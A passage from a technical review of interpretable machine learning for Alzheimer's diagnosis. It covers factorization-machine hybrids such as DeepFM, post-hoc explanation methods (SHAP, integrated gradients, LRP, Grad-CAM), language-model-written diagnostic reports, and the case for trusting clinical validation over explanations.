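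In DeepFM, the same vectors, which serve as the features' embeddings, feed both halves. The factorization machine takes their inner products, while the deep network receives the embeddings joined end to end and passes them through several layers. The model adds the two outputs and converts the sum from log-odds into a probability:

*probability* = sigmoid(*factorization machine* + *deep network*)

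Training adjusts both halves at once, so the embeddings have to suit both.

Guo and colleagues tested DeepFM on 45 million click records from the advertising company Criteo. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.769 and a factorization machine alone had 0.789. DeepFM's AUC was 4.2% higher than logistic regression's, which puts it at about 0.80. In an extended version of the paper, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2018) reported a live test in Huawei's app market, where DeepFM raised the click rate by more than 10% compared with a well-engineered logistic regression. They judged the design by accuracy and speed, which matter in an app store.

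Ramchandani, Fan and Mostafavi (2020), in *DeepCOVIDNet*, applied the design to public health and wanted explanations as well as forecasts. Their model predicted which of four ranges, from negligible to very high, each US county's new COVID-19 cases would fall into over a week. It was about 64% accurate, compared with at most 33% for always predicting the same range. To find interactions, they ran the trained model on part of the training data and measured how strongly, on average, it responded to each pair of feature groups. This ranks the pairs by strength but doesn't show whether a pair raised or lowered the forecast.

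### The Alzheimer's model

In *Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis via Deep Factorization Machine Models*, Ronge, Nho and colleagues (2021) adapted DeepFM to classify people as normal, MCI or dementia. They objected that earlier researchers had tried to recover interactions from dementia networks only after training, and they wanted the architecture itself to supply them. In one of those earlier studies, Ning and colleagues had calculated the importance of interactions from a network's derivatives, but acknowledged that nobody had yet tested how well those numbers reflected the network's predictions.

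They used 6,844 visits by 1,492 ADNI participants: 2,177 visits with a diagnosis of normal, 3,131 with MCI and 1,536 with dementia. The 109 features came from five sources:

- demographic data
- the volumes of 20 brain regions
- the thickness of the cortex in 34 regions
- amyloid, tau and phosphorylated tau in spinal fluid
- 41 genetic markers that earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's or brain shrinkage

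They left out MMSE scores, and criticised an earlier model for including them.

An embedding layer turns each feature into a vector of 1 to 20 numbers. As in DeepFM, both a factorization machine and a deep network take these vectors as input. The deep network has two hidden layers. For each of the three diagnoses, the model adds the two outputs to get a score, then converts the scores into probabilities.

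Ronge and colleagues divided the participants into five folds with similar mixes of diagnosis, age and sex, and tested on each fold in turn. They used four-fifths of the remaining people as the training set and the rest as a validation set for choosing settings such as the vector length. Only the training set included follow-up visits, so each person in the test set contributed a single visit. No one appeared in both the training and test data, since that overlap would have inflated the accuracy.

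| Model | Median balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Combined model, brain volumes grouped by region | 0.596 |
| Combined model | 0.589 |
| Deep network alone | 0.582 |
| Factorization machine alone | 0.581 |

A fourth competing model, logistic regression with a separate weight for every pair, did worse than all of these. The grouped version has fewer pairs because the volumes of neighbouring structures share one embedding, and its accuracy varied less from fold to fold.

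Ronge and colleagues conclude that their model is more accurate than its competitors. That seems right for the logistic regression, but the other differences are tiny. Each test fold had about 300 people, so a gap of 0.007 or 0.008 is roughly two people per fold. It seems fair to call their model and the other two competitors tied, with accuracy well above the 0.333 expected from guessing and well below what a clinic would need. They also did not test gradient-boosted trees, which *Understanding Structured Health Data through Interaction-Aware Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes as still among the strongest baselines for tabular data.

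The logistic regression failed even though it had the same pairs available as the factorization machine. *LIT-LVM* (Nemati, Huang and Xu, 2025) showed in simulations why learning a separate weight for each pair can fail. With 1,000 examples and 40 features, a standard linear model estimated all 780 pair weights well. With 50 features, the 1,225 pairs outnumbered the examples, and the model's error rose sharply. The Alzheimer's model had 5,886 pairs and, by a rough calculation from the splits, about 4,400 training visits from around 950 people, so shared vectors were a sensible choice.

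### What it found

The leading features for dementia were mostly familiar. Hippocampal volume ranked first and the volume of the neighbouring amygdala ranked third. The top ten also included cortical thickness in the temporal and parietal lobes, the volume of the lateral ventricles, and two combinations of APOE variants, e3-e3 and e4-e4. Ronge and colleagues report that not being Hispanic or Latino had a slightly positive influence on risk. They cite earlier studies in support, but in a volunteer cohort this weight could also reflect who chose to enrol.

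These rankings use the weights *w*ᵢ, taken directly from the linear part of the model. They are fair only if all the features are on a common scale, because a weight per cubic millimetre is not comparable with a weight per gene copy. The paper does not describe any rescaling.

The weights for "normal" had the opposite signs to those for dementia, as they should. Ronge and colleagues called the weights for MCI "incoherent". The top ten features made up 42% of the total importance for dementia and 39.8% for normal, but only 23.7% for MCI. The group attributes this to the variety of people with MCI, which is plausible given how many conditions can cause it.

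The form of the model may have contributed. MCI lies between normal cognition and dementia, so it is most likely when hippocampal volume is intermediate, but a linear term can only rise or fall with volume. The model can still predict MCI at intermediate volumes if the score for normal falls as volume decreases and the score for dementia falls as it increases. The MCI weights are then small, however, and easily obscured by noise. A curve of the kind PANIC uses could peak at intermediate volumes.

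Each of the 5,886 interactions made only a small contribution. Many involved regions in or near the hippocampus, and some joined a brain region to a genetic marker. Ronge and colleagues found the list of interactions hard to interpret because small measurement errors in small regions could change it. Grouping the volumes gave a clearer result. For dementia, the model relied particularly on interactions between APOE and the volumes of the temporal and frontal lobes. For normal people, it relied mainly on the temporal lobe and the ventricles, which the disease affects early.

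### How they ranked the interactions

Ronge and colleagues ran the trained model on the test patients, compared the size of each interaction with the output of the rest of the model, and averaged the resulting share over all patients. This is less direct than looking up the weight for APOE and the temporal lobe, which their description of the interactions as "easily accessible" suggests a person could do.

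The model adds the interaction terms into its score, so using them as an explanation is closer to a built-in explanation than fitting a second model would be. The list of terms for one patient could be quite useful. But the published ranking gives average shares, much as DeepCOVIDNet's does, and does not show which combination of APOE variant and brain volume raises the risk, or by how much. The share for APOE and the temporal lobe also depends on everything else in the score, including the deep network.

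Missing data make the ranking harder to trust. Spinal-fluid values were available at only 1,863 of the 6,844 visits, or 27%, and Ronge and colleagues set the missing ones to zero so as not to lose the other visits. A feature with a value of zero contributes nothing to the linear sum or to any pair. An interaction between tau and hippocampal volume could therefore matter a great deal to patients who had the test and still have a low average, because it was zero for everyone else. (The proportion with results may have been different at the first visits, which made up the test sets.)

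The meaning of a zero also depends on the scale. If the values were standardised first, zero represents an average patient. On the original scale, it represents spinal fluid with no amyloid. Low amyloid in spinal fluid is a sign of Alzheimer's, so a missing test could look like evidence of severe disease.

### A problem in the printed formula

The formula in the paper raises two further questions. Ronge and colleagues define a feature's embedding as *e*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, a learned matrix multiplied by the feature's value. Their interaction term is then (*e*ᵢ·*e*ⱼ)*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ. Since the values are already inside the embeddings, the formula multiplies by them twice. For two features that are single numbers, this gives

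(*A*ᵢ·*A*ⱼ)*x*ᵢ²*x*ⱼ²

Squaring a value removes its sign. In the invented example, the pair of hippocampal volume and e4 would contribute −0.38 × 2.25, or about −0.86, whereas Rendle's formula gives +0.57. A carrier whose hippocampus was 1.5 standard deviations larger than average would get the same −0.86, so the model could not use this term to distinguish a shrunken hippocampus from a large one. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem in DeepFM by computing the weight from the learned vectors alone, so each value is multiplied in only once.

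The formula also doesn't show how interactions differ between diagnoses. The score on the left has a label for the diagnosis, but the interaction term on the right has none. If the term were the same for all three diagnoses, it would cancel out, and the interactions would have no effect on the diagnosis. Ronge and colleagues list different interactions for dementia and normal, and refer to a separate "CN-model" for cognitively normal people, so they may have learned separate vectors for each diagnosis.

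Both points concern the formula as printed, and the program may have worked differently. For yes-or-no features coded as 0 and 1, squaring changes nothing. For a grouped region, *x*ᵢ is a list of several volumes, and the formula doesn't define how to multiply two such lists into one number, so the program must have done something else there. The simplest guess is a notation error. Released code could show what the program did, but the paper doesn't link to any. Three of the four researchers worked at the Lab for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging. None of the repositories pinned on the lab's GitHub page is for this model, but pinned repositories are only a selection.

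### The half that nobody can read

Even with a corrected formula, half of the model would remain a black box. The deep network receives the same embeddings as the factorization machine and can learn the same pairs. Suppose the factorization machine adds 0.57 to a patient's score for the combination of her small hippocampus and e4. The deep network could add another 0.57 for that combination, or subtract 0.57 and cancel it. Someone reading only the factorization machine would see 0.57 in both cases.

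Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2020) described this problem a year earlier, in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, for models that add a linear part to a deep network. Because a deep network can approximate almost any function, it can include a linear function of the same features. Moving any amount of that function from one part to the other leaves the predictions unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the division, which may depend on the training penalties or the random starting values. They concluded that existing models of this type had lost the interpretability that the linear part was supposed to provide.

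The accuracy results make this a practical concern for the Alzheimer's model. The factorization machine and the deep network did equally well alone, so either could have produced most of the combined model's predictions. Ronge and colleagues do not report how much of the score came from each. Their results also suggest the simple alternative of dropping the deep network. This would lower median balanced accuracy by 0.008, about two people per fold, and the factorization machine's terms would then be the entire calculation.

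### Orthogonalization

If the deep network does add something, a step called orthogonalization, which Rügamer and colleagues proposed, can definitely separate its contribution from that of the readable part. It removes from the deep network's output everything the readable part could have expressed.

In an invented example with four patients, the readable part has one feature, with values −1, −1, 1 and 1, and a weight of 0.5. The deep network's outputs for the four are −1, −3, 3 and 1. The multiple of the feature that comes closest to these outputs is 2, which gives −2, −2, 2 and 2. Subtracting these values from the outputs leaves 1, −1, 1 and −1, no part of which can be reproduced by a multiple of the feature. Orthogonalization adds the 2 to the readable part's weight, making it 2.5, and leaves the deep network with the remainder. The original weight of 0.5 was only a fifth of the feature's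 full linear effect.

With many features, the terms of the readable part form a table *X* with a row for each patient and a column for each term. The method multiplies the deep network's last layer of features by *I* − *P*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *P* gives the closest approximation to those features that a weighted sum of the columns of *X* can produce. This subtracts the approximation from the features. To protect interactions as well as main effects, *X* must also have a column for each pair of features.

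Rügamer and colleagues applied the step during training, and *deepregression* (2021) made it available as software. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023) later found that this can slow training and make predictions worse. Networks usually train on small batches of patients. If a batch has fewer patients than *X* has columns, the columns can reproduce any output for that batch, and the deep network learns nothing. Rügamer's solution is to train the model without restrictions and orthogonalize once at the end, using all the training data. The predictions stay the same, as they did for the four patients above, and only their division between the two parts changes.

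The Alzheimer's model is a difficult case even for this version. Its 109 main effects and 5,886 pairs would need 5,995 columns, but there were only about 4,400 training visits, each of which supplies one row. When columns outnumber rows, they can generally reproduce any output the deep network gives for those visits, so orthogonalization would transfer everything to the readable terms and leave nothing in the deep network. The transferred weights would mean little, because infinitely many sets of 5,995 weights would fit equally well. The transferred weights would also no longer be inner products of short vectors, which was the reason for using a factorization machine.

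A workable version would include fewer terms, for example the main effects and a few hundred pairs chosen in advance, or pairs of grouped regions. Readers could then trust that the deep network was not duplicating or cancelling those terms in the training data. They would still not know what the remainder contained, and the division could come out differently in another cohort. (Main effects and interactions can also trade places within the readable part, which orthogonalization against the deep network does nothing to prevent.)

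It is unclear whether dementia models need the remainder. In *Semi-Structured Deep Piecewise Exponential Models* (2020), Kopper, Pölsterl, Wachinger, Rügamer and colleagues had already combined a readable survival model with a deep network to predict when 397 ADNI participants with MCI would progress to dementia. The readable part used age, sex, education, PET and spinal-fluid measurements, and the volume of the left hippocampus. The deep network used the shape of the left hippocampus, represented as a cloud of 1,024 points.

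They measured the error of the predicted probabilities on ten splits of the data. Up to the median follow-up time, the error was 6.3 for the readable model alone and 6.4 for the combined model. Over a longer period, both had an error of 7.8. A method that ignored all patient information had errors of 7.3 and 10.3. The features clearly reduced the error, but adding the deep network did not, and changing its architecture made little difference. With 39 people in each test set, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The shape of one hippocampus may also add little once the model includes its volume.

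### What became of the design

Researchers have continued to combine factorization machines with neural networks, though not always to get readable weights for pairs of features. Deng and Wang (2023) applied what they called a factorization machine combined neural network to diffusion MRI, which traces the bundles of nerve fibres that connect brain regions. They reported 96.95% accuracy when the model used all the white matter. This figure is not comparable with the results of Ronge and colleagues, who used different inputs and reported balanced accuracy. Deng and Wang's explanations map the risk along each fibre bundle, so a doctor can see where the model found signs of disease but gets no weights for pairs of biomarkers. *MRDPDA* uses DeepFM to predict which small RNA molecules are linked to which diseases, a task much closer to recommending films, and modifies DeepFM to improve predictions.

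*Additive Higher-Order Factorization Machines* (Rügamer, 2022) keeps the factorization but leaves out the deep network. It combines Rendle's shortcut with the curves of an additive model. Each pair of features gets a smooth surface, so an interaction can be strong when the hippocampus is badly shrunken and absent when its size is normal. If ten building blocks describe each feature's curve, the pairs among 109 features need 5,886 × 100 weights without the shortcut, or nearly 600,000. With the shortcut and vectors of length five, they need 5,450. The model can also include interactions among three or more features with little extra computation, although few people could interpret them.

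Nemati and colleagues kept the model linear but relaxed the factorization. In *LIT-LVM*, each pair of features has its own weight, and training penalises the weight for straying from the inner product of the two features' vectors. The model is an ordinary linear model with all pairs when there is no penalty, and becomes a factorization machine when the penalty is very large. Compared with four other linear methods on 22 public data sets, it had the best accuracy on 20 and came within one standard error of the best on the other two.

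Nemati and colleagues got mixed results with factorization machines. On one data set, adding a separate weight for every pair lowered the AUC from 0.711 to 0.547, whereas a factorization machine scored 0.699 and *LIT-LVM* scored 0.734. On another, the separate weights raised the AUC from 0.900 to 0.922, so useful interactions were evidently present, but the factorization machine stayed at 0.900. *LIT-LVM* was again the best model, at 0.947. Nemati and colleagues attribute the factorization machine's weaker results to the requirement that every weight be an exact inner product. Relaxing this requirement is also useful for studying biomarkers, because a pair with enough data can have a weight that differs from what the vectors imply, which makes the weight less likely to be a by-product of other pairs.

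## The case for explaining a black-box model after training

Many researchers train whatever model predicts best and explain it afterwards, instead of restricting part of the model so that people can read it. They can replace the model with a better one and keep the same explanation tool, because some post-hoc methods work on any program that turns inputs into outputs. They can also use raw brain scans, which no short formula describes, and examine models that hospitals already use and cannot redesign.

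*Data over dialogue* (2025) describes the appeal of post-hoc explanation as the hope of making a model interpretable without giving up accuracy, but concludes that current methods fall short of this.

### A reply to Rudin

Rudin argued that an explanation that differs from the model must be wrong somewhere. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, but deny that this makes them useless. They judge an explanation by what it helps people do. Human experts often give reasons that do not match the process behind their judgments, and people rely on those reasons anyway. Scientists also learn from simplified models that are literally false.

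Proponents of post-hoc explanations cite an experiment in which radiologists used an AI system to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system's output came with a heatmap. With the heatmap, they were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another experiment, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed.

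In other experiments, however, explanations sometimes made people defer to the AI more, and in one study teams did worse with explanations than without them. Hatherley and colleagues therefore claim only that explanations help under some conditions. They suggest safeguards such as having doctors make their own judgment before seeing the AI's.

The comparison with human experts is the weaker part of their case, as an example in one of their own footnotes shows. A manager cites lack of money when rejecting a proposal but is really worried about losing influence, so finding the money would not change the decision. An unfaithful explanation of a diagnosis has the same defect. If it attributes the prediction to a small hippocampus and that measurement turns out to be wrong, correcting it may not change the prediction. But a doctor can check this by entering the corrected value and running the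 model again, which is rarely possible with a manager. Being able to run this check is probably a better answer to Rudin than the comparison with experts, because nobody has to take the explanation on trust.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also replies to Rudin. It argues that local explanations should not be rejected for being incomplete, because they can reveal patterns that a global explanation would miss. It recommends refining post-hoc methods and validating them systematically.

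### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it. In a diagnostic model, the players are the features and the payoff is the prediction. The machine learning version is called SHAP, and *Interpreting artificial intelligence models*, a systematic review of Alzheimer's studies, found that studies frequently used it.

Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when only the features in a set *S* are known. With *d* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

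*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of features that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature *i* is added to *S*. The formula therefore averages the effect of adding feature *i* over all possible orders.

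The earlier toy model started at log-odds of −2. A small hippocampus added 2, APOE e4 added 1, and having both added another 1. For a patient with both, compared with a person who has neither, there are two possible orders:

| Order | Small hippocampus adds | e4 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus first | 2 | 2 |
| e4 first | 3 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The two values add up to 4, which is the full distance from −2 to the patient's score of 2. Each feature has received half of the interaction, so a reader who sees only 2.5 and 1.5 cannot tell that there was one. (An extension called Shapley interaction values lists it separately.)

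An additive model has no interactions between features. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) proved in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that the most common version of SHAP recovers the curves of such a model, even when the features are strongly correlated. Applied to PANIC's scores, SHAP would return the curves that readers can already see, shifted by a constant. Post-hoc and built-in explanations therefore agree for additive models. In a model with interactions, two patients with the same hippocampal volume can have different Shapley values for it, because each value includes a share of that patient's interactions.

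### Correlated features

To calculate *v*(*S*), the method has to fill in values for the features that are not in *S*. Observational SHAP averages the model's output over people who match the patient on the known features. Interventional SHAP keeps the known features fixed and draws the rest from the whole population, ignoring any correlation between the two groups of features.

Suppose 40 out of 100 people have both a small hippocampus and wide ventricles, 40 have neither, 10 have only a small hippocampus and 10 have only wide ventricles. A model adds 2 to the score for a small hippocampus and ignores the ventricles. The average score is 1 and a patient with both features scores 2, which leaves a difference of 1 to divide between the two features.

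Interventional SHAP attributes the full 1-point increase in the score to the hippocampus. In observational SHAP, learning that the ventricles are wide raises the expected score from 1 to 1.6, because 40 of the 50 people with wide ventricles also have a small hippocampus. The ventricles add 0.6 if they are added before the hippocampus and nothing if they are added after it, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.3. The hippocampus gets the remaining 0.7.

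Observational SHAP has credited the ventricles with a prediction that the model made without using them. Rudin thought the analysis of COMPAS had done much the same with race. But interventional SHAP can pair a large, healthy hippocampus with severely widened ventricles, and the model's output for a brain that hardly anyone has may be meaningless. Interventional SHAP is better for finding out what a model used, while observational SHAP is better for finding out which features carry information about its predictions. KernelSHAP, a popular program, approximates the interventional version.

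Calculating either version exactly takes a lot of computation, because the number of sets doubles with each added feature. Ten features form 1,024 sets, and the number of sets for 391 features has 118 digits. Researchers usually approximate the answer by revealing the features one at a time in random order, recording how the output changes at each step, and averaging the results over many orders.

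### A model of dementia and its causes

*AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data* (Xue, Kowshik and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the largest dementia models, which used records from 51,269 people in nine cohorts. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It takes up to 391 clinical features and several kinds of MRI scan, and estimates the probabilities of normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment, dementia and ten causes of dementia, which can occur together.

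Real records are missing many features. During training, the program repeatedly shuffled each person's features and hid all those after a random point in the shuffled order, a procedure inspired by Shapley values. The trained model can therefore make a prediction from whichever features are available. Its AUC for the three main groups was 0.94.

Xue and colleagues compared a transformer with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The two did about equally well on new people from NACC, the main source of training data. On ADNI and the Framingham Heart Study, which neither model had trained on, the transformer's AUC was higher by 0.02 to 0.21. This supports choosing the model that predicts best first and explaining it afterward, since a model has to work in unfamiliar clinics. However, CatBoost is also a black box, so the comparison does not show that an interpretable model would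 have done worse.

Xue and colleagues explained the predictions with Shapley values, which they estimated from random orderings of the features. The main features for "normal" were the cognitive status recorded after neuropsychological testing, a high score on a short cognitive test and good memory. For dementia, they were difficulty with daily activities, poor orientation to time and place, and APOE e4. Most of these are close to what clinicians use to make the diagnosis. CDR scores were not among the model's inputs, but the Shapley values suggest that the clinicians' reasoning could be recovered from other inputs. Post-hoc methods are useful for revealing this kind of circularity.

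The ranking is based on an unusual set of patients, though. For each diagnosis, Xue and colleagues took cases in which the model favoured that diagnosis and kept the 500 with the most complete records. The model would use a different mix of features for a patient whose family doctor has done only a few tests.

The same group later trained a model to predict the results of amyloid and tau PET scans from cheaper information, such as MRI, memory tests and health records. Jasodanand, Kowshik and colleagues, in *AI-driven fusion of multimodal data for Alzheimer's disease biomarker assessment*, report AUCs of 0.79 for amyloid and 0.84 for tau. The data came from 12,185 people in seven cohorts, according to *Physical activity in preclinical Alzheimer disease*. The model can use memory tests without circularity because the labels come from scans. The brain regions that most influenced the model's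 predictions matched the known pattern of tau build-up. Kolachalama (2025), in *Multimodal AI for Biomarker and Etiological Assessment of Dementias*, presents the group's models as a way to screen patients for treatment and clinical trials.

Post-hoc methods can also help researchers investigate errors. *Machine learning for the prediction of amyloid PET positivity*, a 2026 study, combined SHAP with a review of the people its models misclassified. Blood measurements of tau and amyloid had the most influence on the predictions. Several of the apparent mistakes involved people with intermediate amyloid levels, for whom a strict division into positive and negative is somewhat arbitrary. The comparison with measured amyloid probably did more to reveal this than SHAP did, but together they explained the errors more fully than an accuracy figure could.

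Shapley values measure only how far each feature moved a prediction, so researchers can easily conclude too much from them. *Schema-Adaptive Tabular Representation Learning with LLMs for Generalizable Multimodal Clinical Reasoning* (2026) concluded from SHAP results that its model used clinical reasoning, not superficial correlations. A history of seizures raised the model's prediction of Alzheimer's, a history of Parkinson's disease lowered it, and no MRI feature was among the top ten. A model that had learned only correlations could easily produce the same results.

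### Heatmaps for raw scans

In *An imaging and genetic-based deep learning network for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2025) gave their network whole scans because disease can cause changes throughout the brain, and measurements of a few chosen regions may miss some of them. Each scan has more than four million voxels, so revealing them one at a time to estimate Shapley values would take far too long. Heatmap methods are much faster because they use the network's internal calculations, but a hospital that can see only a commercial model's output cannot apply them.

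**Integrated gradients** starts from the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if one voxel became slightly brighter. The gradient at the patient's own scan can be misleading. In the toy model, let *h* and *e* vary from 0 to 1, with a score of −2 + 2*h* + *e* + *he*. For a patient with both features at 1, the gradients are 3 and 2, which add up to 5, but the score is only 4 higher than it would be with both features at 0.

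Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, usually a black image, to the actual scan:

*contribution of voxel i* = (*x*ᵢ − *baseline*ᵢ) × *average gradient along the path*

In the toy model, the average gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are 2.5 and 1.5, which match the Shapley values and add up to 4. The method needs one backward pass through the network for each step along the path, often dozens or hundreds in total. The baseline must also be a sensible comparison. With a black baseline, a black voxel always gets a contribution of zero, even if the tissue missing there is the evidence of disease.

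**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) passes the network's output back one layer at a time. It divides each neuron's share of the output among that neuron's inputs according to how much they contributed, keeping the total the same. Suppose a neuron's output is 2, from contributions of 3, 1 and −2. A common rule gives the positive inputs one and a half times the total, or 3, split into 2.25 and 0.75. The negative input gets −1, which brings the sum back to 2.

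LRP needs only one backward pass. However, someone has to choose its propagation rules, and the result depends on how the network is built. Two networks that produce the same output for every scan can therefore have different LRP maps, whereas integrated gradients would give them the same map.

**Grad-CAM** uses the network's last convolutional layer, which represents the scan as a stack of low-resolution maps. It weights each map by the average gradient of the score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps, discards negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the scan. Grad-CAM also takes one backward pass, but it shows only evidence in favour of a diagnosis.

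A Grad-CAM map can be very coarse. The last layer of Li and colleagues' scan network has 300 positions, so each one stands for about 14 cubic centimetres of the image, several times the volume of a hippocampus. Grad-CAM also assumes that a position in the coarse map corresponds to the same place in the scan. *Keep the Faith* showed that this assumption can fail in prototype networks. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a second, finer map made from gradients.

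### Comparing heatmaps with known anatomy

Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, tested these methods on scans from 502 ADNI participants, 250 with Alzheimer's and 252 controls. They trained convolutional networks of four designs and chose the most accurate, which was also the smallest. It classified 87.2% of people correctly, compared with 81.2% for a linear support vector machine (SVM), which gives every voxel a fixed weight and adds up the results.

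Earlier researchers had mostly judged heatmaps by eye. Wang and colleagues compared theirs with a reference map of where the brain shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, pooled from 77 studies that included 3,817 people and were independent of ADNI. For each method, they made a heatmap of every participant's scan, using a network that had not trained on that person, and averaged the 502 maps. They treated the SVM's weights as a fourth map.

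They measured overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the volume that two maps share divided by the sum of their volumes. It is 0 for maps that do not overlap and 1 for identical maps. Measuring a heatmap's volume requires a cutoff value, and the reference map was smoother than the heatmaps. They therefore tried 17 levels of smoothing and 50 cutoffs for each method, and reported the best of its 850 results.

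They also ran two tests with artificial data, one using images made from a single healthy person's scan and the other using images made from 250 people's scans. They brightened the hippocampus by varying amounts in half of 10,000 noisy images, trained new models to detect the change, and compared the maps with the true outline of the hippocampus.

| Map | Overlap with reference map | Artificial data, one person | Artificial data, 250 people |
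|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.550 | 0.703 | 0.804 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.540 | 0.593 | 0.763 |
| LRP | 0.502 | 0.581 | 0.766 |
| SVM weights | 0.479 | 0.694 | 0.744 |

On the real scans, the heatmaps from all three methods overlapped the reference map better than the SVM's map did, and integrated gradients overlapped it best. All the heatmaps highlighted the hippocampus on both sides. The SVM's map covered most of the grey matter until the researchers smoothed it heavily. Wang and colleagues concluded that heatmaps of deep networks can be more meaningful than maps from linear models.

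The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table. Each overlap is a single number for an averaged map, and the group used the reference map to choose the smoothing and cutoff. The 0.01 difference between integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM doesn't justify preferring either. On the artificial images from one person, the SVM did better than Guided Grad-CAM and LRP.

A more serious objection is that matching known anatomy makes a heatmap plausible, not faithful to the model. If a network had relied on an artefact of image processing, a faithful heatmap would have highlighted the artefact and scored worse than a method that always coloured in the hippocampus. The SVM's map had the lowest overlap on the real scans, even though it is as faithful as a map can be, because the SVM's weights are the model's actual calculation.

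Wang and colleagues could reply that nobody gave the networks or the heatmap methods the reference map. An overlap this large is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the networks had probably learned to use regions that the disease affects. The artificial images provide better evidence, because the hippocampus was the only region with any information about the label, and integrated gradients found it in both tests.

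That is good evidence that the method can locate a simple signal. But the artificial task had only one altered region and used networks with two convolutional layers, whereas the network for real scans had five. The main results come from an average of 502 maps, with the signs removed. These results support using heatmaps to study what a network has learned about patients in general, but they don't show that one patient's heatmap is correct.

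### Reports written by language models

Doctors still have to interpret a list of Shapley values or a coloured brain map. Several groups now give such results to a language model, which writes a report for them. In these systems, one model makes the prediction and another describes it, whereas *AD-Reasoning* produces its diagnosis and its reasons together.

In *DiagnoLLM*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to detect Alzheimer's from 28 features, including biomarkers and genetic data. For each patient, they gave a language model the network's predicted probability and the five features that most influenced it, as ranked by integrated gradients. The language model then wrote one report for doctors and another for patients, each with a decision, a rationale and recommended next steps.

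Three raters with clinical training judged 60 reports. They agreed with every decision and found 94.2% of the reports actionable. But they found that only 45% cited the key features and only 17.5% connected the evidence logically to the conclusion. One report for a doctor gave only the patient's age as the reason, although other features had influenced the prediction more. The abstract describes the reports as accurate and actionable but omits the weakest results.

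The raters accepted every decision even though most of the explanations were poor. This may be because the decisions were all sensible, or because a confidently worded report is enough to persuade people. Readers could also easily mistake the recommendations for part of the network's output. The network had learned to predict a diagnosis, so advice about managing a patient's cholesterol came from the language model.

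Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write the reports. Current language models would very likely write more coherent reports that are easier to use. But readers could then find it harder to notice when a report gives a textbook account of Alzheimer's instead of explaining what the network based its diagnosis on.

*From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that screens for cognitive impairment from 30-second speech recordings. SHAP identified the words that most influenced the prediction, and a language model related them to areas such as vocabulary and executive function. The language model then interpreted separate measurements of the person's speech and combined both interpretations into a brief report. For one person with Alzheimer's, the report treated vague words such as "something" as signs of difficulty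 finding the right word.

Two doctors reviewed 70 reports, with a reported 98% agreement. Five other clinicians gave the system an average usability score of 82 out of 100. But all 70 reports came from cases the screening model had classified correctly. Doctors most need an explanation when the model is wrong, and this review could not show whether the reports would help them in those cases or make the error more convincing.

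The reports also include separate speech measurements that the screening model never received. These describe the patient but not the reasons for the prediction. The model did use the sound of the voice and the person's age group, but SHAP covered neither. If slow speech or old age had produced the prediction, the report would still have discussed vocabulary. Haghbin and colleagues plan to add explanations that cover the sound.

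*NEURON* (2026) rated how well explanations made sense clinically on a scale from 0 to 1. Raw SHAP results scored 0.270, and narratives based on them scored 0.793. The narratives covered 94.2% of the total SHAP contribution. High coverage shows that a narrative is close to the SHAP results, but if those results misrepresent the model, the narrative will repeat the error in more persuasive language.

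Showing the evidence next to the narrative can limit this risk. *CHiRPE* (2026), a system that looks for signs of psychosis risk in interviews, picks out the sentence that contributed most to the prediction. Its narrative summary includes a quotation from the person interviewed, so a clinician can compare the summary with what the person said. A dementia report could print the most influential features and their scores beside the text. A doctor reading the *DiagnoLLM* report that mentioned only age would then have seen the stronger features it left out.

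## The case for trusting validation instead of explanations

An explanation can describe exactly how a model diagnosed Alzheimer's in a healthy person, so a doctor who knows which features influenced a prediction still doesn't know whether it is right. Some researchers therefore think trust in a model should depend on how well it performs on patients from other hospitals, whether its probabilities are accurate, and whether doctors who use it make better diagnoses. Two well-known statements of this view are *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) and *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021).

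### Why explanations may not deserve trust

Babic and colleagues criticize post-hoc explanations because they may not give the real reasons for a prediction. A doctor who reads them may gain only what the article calls "ersatz understanding", the false impression of understanding the model better. The explanations can also be unstable, since changing a few pixels in an image might produce a very different explanation, and even experts may not know why.

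Explanations could also make a misdiagnosis harder to investigate, because an approximate explanation can lead investigators to the wrong cause. Many systems contain several black boxes, so investigators would have to combine several approximate explanations.

Babic and colleagues also worry that readers tend to turn explanations into stories that fit what they already believe. They point to medicine's long history of treatments that doctors believed in until someone found they didn't work.

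They want regulators to rely more on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. When they wrote, most AI devices had entered the US market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a trial. They compare medical AI to prescription drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug, but they trust it because the FDA approved it and other experts have examined it.

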